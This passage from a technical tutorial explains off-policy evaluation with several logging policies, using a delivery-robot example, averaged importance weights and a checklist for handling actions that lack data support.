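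Suppose the company now has 10,000 trips with the baseline and 100 with policy B, and none had an accident. If it weights each trip by the policy that produced it, the 100 new trips each get a weight of 1. Almost certainly, none of the baseline trips consists of ten "fast" choices, so they all get a weight of 0. Dividing the weighted total by all 10,100 trips gives an estimate of about 0.01 for policy B. The company would get a better estimate from the 100 new trips alone.

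Agarwal and co-authors studied this problem in 2017. Their remedy is to divide by the average probability of the logged actions under all the logging policies:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,p_{\pi_j}(\tau)},$$

where policy $\pi_j$ produced $n_j$ of the $n$ trips. The environment's probabilities cancel as before. A trip with ten "fast" choices now gets a weight of about 101, and the estimate is 1. Agarwal and co-authors proved that this version never has a higher variance than the one with separate weights. In 2021, Kallus and co-authors derived an estimator that reaches the lowest possible variance in large samples by also using a good reward prediction.

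The formula averages the probabilities of whole trips. Averaging the policies at each choice and then multiplying the resulting probabilities would bring back the bias that can arise when one averaged policy replaces many.

With these weights, an action has support if at least one logging policy sometimes took it. A log from another operator that used "override" could therefore supply the missing data, but only if its robots, streets and accident records were comparable. A log from robots with better brakes would make "override" look safer than it is for the first operator's robots.

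### An order of choices

A practitioner who finds that a policy lacks support can take the options roughly in order of cost and risk.

1. Drop the unsupported action if the goal doesn't depend on it. The delivery company wants faster trips, so it can evaluate policy A and forget about "override". Where mistakes are cheap and similar states have support, a cap may give better results.
2. Compute the worst-case range, or the range for the difference if the choice is between two candidates. If the whole range lies on one side of the required value, the decision needs no further assumption.
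3. If the range is too wide, find out how strong an assumption about smoothness or the underlying mechanism would settle the matter. Ask people who know the system whether they believe it, before they see which decision it favors.
4. Look for other logs that contain the action under comparable conditions, and combine them using the averaged probabilities.
5. Collect new data where failure does no harm, such as on a closed track. Only then use the new policy for a small share of real trips, with a limit on harm as well as on average performance. Record the probability of every choice.
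6. If no acceptable experiment can provide the missing evidence, keep the baseline's behavior in those states. For "override" on public streets, the company will probably end up here.
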